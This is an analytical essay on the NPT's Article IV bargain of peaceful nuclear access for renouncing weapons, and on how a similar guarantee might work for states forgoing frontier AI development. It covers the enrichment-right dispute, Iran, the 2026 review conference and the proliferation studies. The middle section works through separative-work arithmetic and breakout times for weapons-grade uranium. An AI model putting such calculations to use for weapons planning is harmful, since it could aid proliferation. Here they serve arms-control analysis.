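# Guaranteed access to peaceful AI in return for forgoing frontier development: the model of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

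## What does Article IV of the nuclear treaty promise, and what would an AI version promise?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 states parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Nearly all of them have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the other parties to help them with it.

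Several writers on AI have proposed a similar exchange, in which a state that does not build the most powerful AI systems is assured the use of AI from other states. An access guarantee is a promise of such use, covering AI models, computing power or technical help. The supplier state provides the technology, and the recipient state receives it in return for restraint. Nuclear comparisons are common in this field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI.

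### Who gave up what

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and agrees, in Article II, not to make nuclear explosives, receive them from anyone, or seek or accept help in making them. In Article III, these states also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful programme, including material the state produces itself.

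The five nuclear-weapon states gave up much less. Article I forbids them to hand over nuclear weapons or help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Members of Iran's parliament were discussing withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

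### From Atoms for Peace to a bargain

Countries were offered peaceful nuclear technology before they were asked to give up nuclear weapons. On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that governments with nuclear stockpiles give part of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency (Eisenhower, 1953, *Atoms for Peace*). The agency would store the material and allot it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for "power-starved areas". Eisenhower did not ask recipients to renounce the bomb, and he saw it as an advantage that the plan could start before anyone had agreed on a worldwide system of inspection. The arms-control benefit would come from the donors, whose stockpiles would shrink as they contributed material.

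The IAEA has placed conditions on the states it helps since it began work in 1957. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not further "any military purpose". The same body therefore arranges supplies of material and equipment, trains scientists, and polices how its help is used. But a state could accept that help, keep it strictly civilian, and still build a bomb with material from elsewhere. The NPT closed this gap for the states that joined, because they renounced nuclear weapons and opened their whole nuclear programme to safeguards.

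Later accounts often combine these steps. In a series of blog posts on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author describe Eisenhower's initiative as a grand bargain that traded access to peaceful technology for oversight and limits on weapons. That fairly describes what the initiative became over fifteen years, but the speech itself contained only the offer.

### Paragraph 1 of Article IV: a freedom

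Under the first of Article IV's two paragraphs, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They hold this right "without discrimination" and "in conformity with Articles I and II".

In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) draws on thirty years in nuclear diplomacy at the US State Department to argue that this wording recognises a right states already had as part of their sovereignty, rather than granting a new one. Because the right is tied to Articles I and II, it does not cover a programme that works towards a weapon. On Goodman's reading, it also does not cover a programme that a government runs in secret, since Article III requires monitoring.

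Paragraph 1 of Article IV does not oblige anyone to supply anything, so a country with no reactors and no money to buy one has the full right to peaceful nuclear energy but gets no electricity from it.

Governments still wanted the right to peaceful nuclear energy in writing, rich ones as much as poor ones. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, records an April 1967 speech by Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister. Brandt told parliament that the country would accept nothing that hindered the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and that its future as a modern industrial state depended on this. Freedom from interference was valuable to countries like West Germany, which already had the engineers and the money. Countries without them needed the help promised in Article IV's second paragraph.

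### Paragraph 2: a duty to help

Shaker traces how the second paragraph grew in stages. The drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union proposed in August 1967 gave the parties only a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information and to contribute to the further development of civilian nuclear energy. Mexico persuaded the negotiators to make contributing an obligation. Nigeria pressed for the words "undertake to facilitate", arguing that a right to participate in an exchange means little if no one else has to take part. Italy wanted an assurance that states could always rely on a supply of nuclear materials. It did not get one, but the negotiators added "equipment" and "materials" to what the parties would exchange. After Chile raised the needs of less developed countries, the negotiators added the article's last phrase, on "the needs of the developing areas of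 the world".

The finished paragraph contains two duties. All parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also co-operate in the further development of peaceful applications, especially on the territory of non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty. This second duty applies to any technically advanced party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, and the same country can supply one branch of nuclear technology while receiving help in another.

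While the treaty was under discussion, American officials gave different impressions of how much these duties required. At the United Nations, the US delegate described the right to share as a commitment to action by the nuclear powers and all others able to contribute. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that the parties would have to co-operate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might well be a factor.

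Goodman takes the narrower view, and the negotiating record supports it. Several countries proposed amendments to spell out rights to particular fuel technologies and a duty to supply nuclear fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States also made clear that the paragraph would not override export controls or intellectual property rights, or compel a supplier to provide anything. So Article IV creates a general duty to help, but no state can use it to demand a particular reactor or fuel shipment from another.

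Even so, the promise has had some substance. By Goodman's figures, the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 per cent more than rising prices, population and membership can explain. Over the same period, the number of countries with nuclear power rose from six to more than thirty, mostly through agreements between governments and contracts between companies.

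States outside the treaty can get much of the same help as members, which gives them less reason to join. AI writers seldom mention this weakness in the exchange. Shaker concludes from the word "especially" that co-operation is not confined to parties. William Rogers, the US Secretary of State, said the same when a senator asked whether the treaty distinguished between signers and non-signers. After the first review conference in 1975, the United States and some other suppliers began to favour treaty members in certain kinds of aid. They did not extend the preference to exports of nuclear installations, and the US export law of 1978 still allowed co-operation with non-members that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

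### The AI terms

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. In training, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular language, task or user, and it usually needs far less computing than the original training.

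Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. Ten thousand chips running at full speed, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

With hosted access, the user sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor use and cut it off. This is the clearest example of revocable access, which the supplier can end, leaving the recipient with little it can still use. If the supplier instead hands over a copy of the model's weights, that copy is much harder to take back.

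A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence. A recipient state would give up frontier development, which means training models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached.

### Article IV rewritten for AI

Proposals differ in detail, and some ask much more of the supplier states than others do. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", joins a broad sharing of benefits to domestic regulation of frontier AI and to limits on what non-participating states can buy, as Hatz summarises it. A treaty that followed the NPT's structure closely would look roughly like this:

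| Part of the exchange | NPT | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gives up | Making or receiving nuclear explosives, or accepting help to make them (Article II) | Frontier development, and outside help with it |
| How others check | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material (Article III) | Inspection of data centres and of large training runs |
| The freedom | Peaceful research, production and use (Article IV, paragraph 1) | Research on AI and use of it below the frontier, including building smaller models |
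| The duty to supply | Fullest possible exchange, and help for developing countries (Article IV, paragraph 2) | Models, compute, fine-tuning and technical help |

An AI version would also take on the IAEA's double task of promoting a technology and preventing its misuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses how governments can promote frontier models' contribution to "peace, health and prosperity", a phrase from the IAEA statute, while preventing unsafe or illegitimate development.

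The freedom to use peaceful AI would be easier to draft than the duty to supply it. That duty would have to be much stronger than its nuclear model, because Article IV does not guarantee supply in the ordinary sense. If drafters copied its language, a recipient state could expect general help but could not insist on a particular model or amount of compute. Private companies also own many of the leading models, so a supplier government would be promising something it does not own, and the United States took the position in 1968 that Article IV did not affect intellectual property rights.

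The recipient would also give up more under an AI version. During the NPT talks, some non-nuclear-weapon states worried about "spin-off", the civilian technology that the nuclear powers might gain from weapons work while others went without. The treaty's preamble promises to share such by-products. According to Shaker, the United States replied that there was hardly anything to share. Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the industrial spin-off "infinitesimal", and Sweden's delegate agreed that civilian reactor research no longer needed knowledge from weapons programmes. A country could therefore renounce nuclear weapons and lose almost nothing in electricity or medicine.

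Frontier AI differs from nuclear technology because the model that a recipient agrees not to build is itself the civilian product. Hatz reviews critics of the nuclear analogy who argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. This breadth makes access to AI worth more to a recipient than access to reactors was, but a recipient that has built its economy around someone else's models also has more to lose if the supply stops.

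The nuclear treaty's ban on nuclear explosives covers the same object today as it did in 1968, but "the most capable level yet reached" in AI rises whenever someone trains a better model. An AI treaty would have to either let the permitted level rise too or set a specific limit, for instance in FLOP, and revise it as developers learn to do more with less compute.

### The trouble with what the treaty permits

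Both versions rely on permitted activities being clearly separate from forbidden ones, but in the nuclear case some are not. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, to as little as 3 per cent for reactor fuel and about 90 per cent for weapons, by Shaker's figures. Centrifuges that a state installs to make reactor fuel can later enrich uranium for weapons. The NPT does not ban enrichment under safeguards, and governments still dispute whether Article IV protects it.

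A state with a plant that can make bomb fuel has a latent capability, meaning that it could soon make a bomb using materials, equipment and skills it has for permitted purposes. Its breakout time is how long that would take once it decided to do so. Civilian trade, and Atoms for Peace in particular, sped up the spread of these plants, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to. Many countries have resisted since then, though they had already done much of the work needed to make one.

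Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but Hatz and a co-author point out in their blog series that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. A supplier of chips, model weights or training skills therefore has no agreed way to measure how much closer it has brought the recipient to the frontier.

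## Does the right to peaceful nuclear energy include enrichment, and how near does enrichment bring a state to a bomb?

Article IV protects peaceful "research, production and use" of nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel). Both technologies can supply either reactors or bombs, and governments have disagreed since the 1960s about whether the right covers them. The disagreement is partly legal and partly about how long other governments would have to react if a state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant decided to build a bomb. Some of that timing can be calculated.

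### Where does "manufacture" begin?

The right in Article IV has to conform to Article II, which forbids most members to manufacture nuclear explosives, so the scope of the right depends on where manufacture begins. As Shaker recounts, Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, raised this problem in February 1966, describing manufacture as a long ladder with many rungs. She said that banning only the last rung would come late, after a state had taken most of the decisions that lead to a bomb, while banning the lowest would mean policing politicians' thoughts and laboratory research. She asked whether the negotiators could find a point in between.

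A month later, Burma's delegate proposed drawing the line at the production of fissionable material, calling it "an important dividing line", according to Robert Zarate's chapter in Sokolski's edited volume *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010). A Soviet draft of 1965 had been stricter, forbidding states even to "prepare for the manufacture" of nuclear weapons. The final treaty includes neither provision.

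Switzerland sought the opposite assurance in November 1967. It told the United States and the Soviet Union, which were drafting the text together, that it understood "manufacture" to exclude enrichment and plutonium extraction for civil purposes, and suggested that they could confirm this.

The United States came close to doing so. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate that manufacture could not be fully defined at that time, and offered a test of purpose instead. Facts indicating that an activity was aimed at an explosive would tend to show a violation, and safeguards would help to reduce suspicion but would not be conclusive. "Neither uranium enrichment nor the stockpiling of fissionable material" for a peaceful programme would break Article II, he said, so long as safeguards applied. Goodman adds that American negotiators had told other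 governments the same thing, and he treats their statements as authoritative because of the joint drafting.

The General Assembly leaned toward the same view when it commended the treaty in June 1968. It stated in the preamble to its resolution that signatories would be able to acquire "equipment for the processing, use and production of nuclear material" for peaceful purposes.

Opponents of a right to enrich often cite Mexico. *NPT Time to Call Iran's Bluff*, in the Wall Street Journal, says that Mexican delegates proposed a guarantee of access to the "entire fuel cycle", and that British, Swedish and Burmese delegates explained that the negotiators had to refuse because making fuel was too close to making bombs. But the speeches that Zarate quotes came before the proposal. Mexico made it in September 1967, whereas the Swedish and Burmese speeches date from early 1966 and the British one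 from 1962.

The Mexican text that Shaker prints does not mention a fuel cycle. It would have given advanced countries a "duty to contribute" to the "production, industries, and other applications" of peaceful nuclear energy. Canada feared an unrestricted obligation to meet every request, and Britain worried that some countries would expect to receive for nothing what others had worked hard to produce. The drafters weakened the duty but kept much of the rest, and Shaker considers the Mexican proposal the principal basis of Article IV. Sokolski's volume attributes a different phrase, "the entire technology of reactors and fuels", to Spanish and Mexican proposals together. Goodman confirms that the negotiators declined to write in a right to the whole fuel cycle. But the objections to Mexico's text that Shaker records concerned cost and the lack of limits on the duty, not bombs.

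### The broad reading

On the broad reading, a state may carry out any nuclear activity short of making an explosive, as long as the purpose is peaceful and the IAEA can inspect the activity. Iran holds the strongest form of this view. In a March 2026 working paper, it argued that the right extends to enrichment and reprocessing and that nobody may attach conditions to it (described in Pandey, 2026, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*). The Non-Aligned group, mostly developing countries, claims that each member has a sovereign right to set its own fuel-cycle policy. In 2010, Sokolski also counted Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and South Africa among supporters of the broad reading.

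Foster's testimony is the best evidence for the broad reading. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton takes the testimony to mean that the treaty permits nearly anything short of building a weapon, under safeguards and with peaceful intent. He grants that one paragraph from a Senate hearing hardly settles a question of international law, and he thinks intent is impossible to establish in practice. Later conduct also supports this reading. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium as treaty members, and the 2010 review conference agreed that members should respect each other's fuel-cycle policies.

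Being permitted to do something is weaker than having a right to it, and the United States has at times tried to take a position between the two. Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, set out that position for the 2005 review conference. *NPT Article IV* (Ford, 2005) describes the treaty as "silent" on whether members in good standing have a right to the full fuel cycle. It argues that they should enjoy the benefits of nuclear energy but have no right to receive any particular technology, least of all a risky one.

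Other parts of the US government were less careful. In 2007 the Department of Energy wrote that all members "retain the right to pursue enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes". Leading members of a congressional committee asked the State Department to clarify. Ford later wrote, in a chapter for Sokolski's volume, that the reply took four months and avoided the question. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, complain that both the Bush and Obama administrations conceded that such a right existed.

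### The narrow reading

People who read the right narrowly argue from the treaty's purpose. If a treaty against proliferation entitled every member to everything except the final assembly of a bomb, it would give legal cover to the proliferation it was meant to stop.

Zarate finds limits on the right in the treaty's wording. He reads "without discrimination" together with the preamble, which refers to sharing the benefits of nuclear technology. Other states can provide those benefits without handing over the technology. The requirement to conform with Articles I and II rules out activities that would help to make a weapon. Because Article III requires safeguards, he infers that the treaty does not protect any activity that inspectors cannot effectively safeguard.

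He supports this with the treaty's handling of peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s several governments hoped to dig canals and mines with nuclear charges. Since inspectors could not have kept such devices from military use, under Article V only the nuclear-weapon states would keep them, and other states would get the service at low cost. Zarate would treat enrichment the same way, with states receiving fuel but not having their own enrichment plants. An obvious weakness in the comparison is that the negotiators wrote the ban on explosive devices into the treaty and could have done the same for enrichment, but didn't.

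The narrow case then depends mostly on what counts as an effective safeguard. The standard goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, an American government study of how to control atomic energy. The report called for warning signals early enough for other nations to act. It concluded that inspection could not provide such warning while national governments ran the plants, and proposed that an international authority run them instead.

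Sokolski cites a later case, in which Japan announced in 2003 that 206 kilograms of plutonium had gone missing from its accounts at a pilot reprocessing plant over about 15 years. The IAEA assumed that the material was stuck in the plant's pipes and found the loss within permissible limits. A further worry with enrichment is that a diversion could happen too quickly for anyone to stop it, even if inspectors noticed it promptly.

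Ford considers the narrow reading better but accepts that both readings are legally available. In the milder version of the narrow reading, no state has a right to enrich, and governments decide case by case how much risk to accept. In the stronger version, any enrichment by a non-nuclear-weapon state violates the treaty. Ford sees problems with this version because a vague text drafted by a committee is more likely to be a way of avoiding a disagreement than a hidden ban, and because Article I's prohibition on helping others build weapons binds only the nuclear-weapon states.

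The documents best support Goodman's position that the treaty generally permits enrichment under safeguards but gives no state a claim to receive the technology. Those who read the right narrowly have no good answer to Foster's testimony, but their point about warning time is still serious because it does not depend on what anyone intended in 1968.

### How much of the work is already done in reactor fuel?

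A state with an enrichment plant has a latent capability to build a bomb. Analysts usually start from separative work to estimate its breakout time. Separative work is the effort needed to split uranium into a part richer in uranium-235 and a part poorer in it. Engineers measure it in separative work units, which have the dimension of mass and are usually expressed in kilograms.

The calculation assigns each kilogram of uranium a value that depends only on x, the share of uranium-235 in it:

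V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the value of everything that comes out, product and waste, minus the value of the feed that went in:

Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and the small letters are their shares of uranium-235. Suppose the product is 1 kilogram at 90 per cent, the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, and the waste still contains 0.3 per cent. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out somewhere, which fixes the amount of feed:

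F = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.2 kg

That leaves 217.2 kilograms of waste. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work is then 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

The same formula gives the work already done at any lower level of enrichment. Producing a kilogram of uranium at 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel, takes 5.28 units. Making 1 kilogram at 90 per cent requires 24.2 kilograms of this uranium, if the waste again leaves at 0.3 per cent. Producing those 24.2 kilograms takes 128 units, which is 66 per cent of the total work needed to reach 90 per cent.

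| Uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done (units) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 140 | 218 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 24 | 24.2 kg | 128 | 66% |
| 20% | 4 | 4.6 kg | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 1.5 kg | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 kg | 193 | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 4 per cent, the level used in reactor fuel, although the percentages make this look like a small step. Enrichment removes uranium-238, and natural uranium contains 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235. Reaching 4 per cent removes 116 of those 140. By mass, this first step discards 194 of the original 218 kilograms, while the step from 60 to 90 per cent discards half a kilogram. The early step takes more work largely because there is more material to separate.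 The exact shares vary slightly with how much uranium-235 is assumed to remain in the waste. If the waste contains 0.2 per cent, for instance, reaching reactor grade takes 68 per cent of the work.

The time a plant needs to enrich enough uranium for a bomb depends on its capacity and on how enriched its starting material is. The IAEA considers that it can no longer rule out a bomb once there are 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. That is about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent, which takes some 5,400 units of work to produce from natural uranium. A hypothetical plant that did 5,000 units a year would need 13 months. Given enough starting material, it would need about 19 weeks from uranium at 4 per cent, five weeks from 20 per cent and nine days from 60 per cent. These figures leave out any delay in changing over the plant and the time to build the weapon.

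Plants that serve power reactors are far larger than this. Shaker gives a capacity of 400,000 units a year for Britain's Capenhurst plant in the 1970s, which was small compared with American plants. Counting only the enrichment effort required, that capacity would be enough for about 75 of the IAEA's significant quantities a year. A state can therefore have a sincere civilian programme and still be able to break out quickly.

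### Iran

Iran signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature and ratified it in February 1970. Much of its secret nuclear work became public in August 2002. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had carried out undeclared activities, and in September 2005 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Goodman thinks this concealment matters more than any theory of Article IV, because safeguarded work can no longer be presumed peaceful once a state has hidden some of its nuclear work. Iran has continued to insist that it has a right to enrich. Pandey thinks Iran's reading is perhaps not legally incorrect, because Article IV neither grants a right to enrich nor forbids enrichment.

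The nuclear deal Iran made with six other governments in 2015 limited enrichment without addressing whether the NPT includes a right to enrich. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and, for 15 years, could hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound its plants process. A stock of that size contains less than 8 kilograms of uranium-235, under a third of the IAEA's significant quantity. The deal also limited the number of centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated that these terms lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

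President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran later raised its enrichment to 60 per cent, well beyond civilian needs, which Pandey interprets as both a protest and a bargaining tactic. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. The IAEA estimated in 2025 that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent and more than 6,000 kilograms enriched up to 5 per cent. The 60 per cent stock alone contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, over ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Iran had already done about 98 per cent of the work needed to enrich that stock to weapons grade.

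Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after Oman's foreign minister had reported significant progress in talks between Washington and Tehran, and this time a war followed. Bombing can destroy a plant, but it does not remove the engineers' knowledge, and it may miss the enriched uranium. Pandey cites an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggesting that Iran moved much of its 60 per cent uranium, possibly all of it, to Isfahan before the June 2025 strikes. In the spring of 2026, more than 21 hours of talks in Islamabad ended without progress on the dispute over enrichment.

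The strikes have at least interrupted production. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, expected Iran's major enrichment sites to stay out of operation for quite some time. It proposed that Iran suspend enrichment for at least a year and send its stock abroad. In return, the United States would recognise Iran's Article IV rights and later accept low-level enrichment within a consortium of Gulf states.

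Iran is still a party to the treaty. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty Heading Toward Its Twilight Years?* lists only North Korea, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan outside it in 2026. In March 2026, according to Iranian media reports that Pandey cites, a bill to withdraw was being fast-tracked. Withdrawal would end Iran's promise under Article II and its duty under the treaty to accept inspection, so other governments would lose their main legal means of constraining its nuclear programme.

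### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the treaty met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 for their regular review. Iran and the Non-Aligned group had set out their interpretations of Article IV beforehand. *Why the Promise of Pillar 3 is on Shaky Ground*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, presented the attacks on Iran's facilities as an Article IV problem too, because they raised doubts about supplier states whose own actions undermine the right. Energy Central reported that the American representative, Christopher Yeaw, called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary" on 29 April.

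That was stricter than the American position of 2005, and the United States was not applying it to every country. In late 2025 the White House had announced support for a process leading to civil enrichment in South Korea. *Balancing Global Uranium Enrichment Needs and Proliferation Risks*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, calls the two policies contradictory. They are easier to reconcile if the United States bases its position on how much it trusts each government, but that approach is hard to reconcile with a right that members hold "without discrimination".

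The conference adopted nothing on Article IV or any other subject. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of a final document and said his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy," according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). In the last version, a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons was still in brackets, which mark unsettled text. Thomas (2026), in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9*, describes a dispute between the United States and Iran over singling Iran out in this way. Viet saw no consensus and withheld the document, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. It was the third review conference in a row to fail.

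Even if the conference had adopted the draft document, the dispute over enrichment would probably have remained unsettled. Kimball (2026) explains in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Iran already cites the text agreed in 2000 to support a right that covers the whole fuel cycle, while Sokolski cites the same text because it makes the right conditional on Article III as well as Articles I and II. Before the conference, Goodman predicted that the only wording on rights that could win consensus would be a quotation from the treaty without elaboration.

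### Naming the sensitive step

The negotiators could have adopted a workable line in 1966 but did not. Explicitly banning enrichment would probably have kept some states out of the treaty, since West Germany, Italy and Japan all wanted a free hand with civilian nuclear technology or a secure supply of fuel, while an explicit right to enrich would have alarmed the governments that saw fuel-making as the first step to a bomb. The word "peaceful" let both groups sign. It also meant that the dispute would return whenever a distrusted government built a plant, by which time that government had invested money and prestige in it.

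The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead named enrichment explicitly and set numerical limits on the enrichment level and the stockpile, so inspectors could measure compliance without guessing at intentions. The deal lasted only as long as the governments involved wanted it to, but while it was in force they had little need to argue about what "peaceful" meant.

An access guarantee for AI that promised "peaceful" or "beneficial" use would leave a worse gap than the NPT's, because a recipient state could describe almost any training run as peaceful and might well be telling the truth. The drafters would have to say which activities bring a recipient close to frontier development, and whether the guarantee covers them. Candidates include training above a FLOP limit and possessing a frontier model's weights.

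Somebody would also have to keep the list up to date. The Acheson-Lilienthal report expected the boundary between safe and dangerous nuclear work to shift as knowledge grew, and it called for its proposed international authority to keep re-examining that boundary. The closest equivalent under the NPT is the review conference, which needs the agreement of everyone present and last agreed on a text about peaceful uses in 2010.

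## Did peaceful nuclear assistance spread nuclear weapons?

Article IV's duty to help makes sense only if suppliers can build up a country's civilian nuclear programme without bringing it much closer to a bomb. Political scientists have tested this using some fifty years of nuclear trade and reached conflicting answers, largely because they count different things as help, from signed agreements to bomb designs. India's 1974 nuclear test is probably the best-known case of peaceful help contributing to a bomb, but the studies classify even that case differently.

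### India's 1974 test

In 1955 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor, later known as CIRUS. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada supplied half of the reactor's initial uranium fuel, and the United States supplied the other half and the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor and its fissile material only for peaceful purposes. Indian scientists and engineers also trained at American laboratories under Atoms for Peace.

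Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons in a reactor while absorbing very few of them, so the reactor can run on natural uranium and the operator needs no enrichment plant. Some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. As a rule of thumb, such a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At that rate, CIRUS could make roughly 10 kilograms a year if it ran at full power for 250 days, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb. India built a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium and used its nuclear energy programme to justify it, as Miller recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

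On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and described it as a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had never joined the NPT, so it was not bound by Article II. Its earlier promise of peaceful use left open whether that could include an explosion. Canada had agreed to build the reactor two years before the IAEA began work, and it was not under safeguards, so inspectors could not have raised the alarm.

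The United States was slow to admit its own part. In *Cirus Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, a writer who was then working on legislation to reorganise the US Atomic Energy Commission recalls an American official saying that the plutonium came from the Canadian reactor, not from the safeguarded power plant the United States had supplied. The official told the writer, "This is a Canadian problem, not ours," and it took the writer two years to find out that this was false.

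The Carnegie Endowment calls Canada, more than any Indian scientist, "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". That seems too strong. India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and had watched China test a bomb in 1964, so it had reasons of its own to want one, and its own engineers separated the plutonium and built the device. India later built a larger plutonium-producing reactor itself, which suggests that it could have managed without CIRUS eventually, although by then its engineers had about 25 years of experience with the Canadian one. The foreign help probably saved India years of work. It also came in identifiable pieces, the reactor and the heavy water, which the suppliers could have withheld or put under inspection. (After the test they tightened their export rules.)

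### Does ordinary civilian help lead to weapons?

One case cannot show how often this happens. Bangladesh, Denmark, Jamaica, Peru and many other countries have had research reactors and never built a bomb.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, for one state to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how with another for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers tend to consider innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann also presents case studies of India and Pakistan, and concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

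Peaceful nuclear assistance probably spreads weapons by making it cheaper to acquire the physicists, engineers and some of the reactor experience that a weapons programme needs. A government that would never have started a programme from nothing might start one once it has these, particularly if it fears a neighbour.

But some agreements led to very little. Miller, who reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Fuhrmann, names 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. They include Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria are also on the list, and all five pursued nuclear weapons at some point, according to the coding Miller uses. The two studies can disagree about much the same history because Miller counts these five as states that pursued weapons without a nuclear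 energy programme, whereas Fuhrmann counts them as states that received help and then pursued weapons, if their agreements came first.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, measured assistance more concretely, by whether a country had ever received foreign help in building a research or power reactor. Countries that had received such help were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons in every version of the model, though the association was statistically significant only in some. Kroenig suggests that the NPT's bargain may be working.

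This result appears only in an endnote, but it is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on whether the Article IV exchange works. It is weak evidence because suppliers may prefer to build reactors for countries they already trust, and because the measure includes help that countries received before the treaty existed, or outside it, as India did.

### Help with the dangerous steps

Kroenig mainly studied what the article calls sensitive assistance. The term covers helping to design or build nuclear weapons, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and helping with enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. It excludes scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services and reactors.

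Kroenig examined 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found that twelve had received sensitive assistance. He estimated the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year. After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, he found that this chance was 711 per cent higher for recipients, or about eight times that of other countries.

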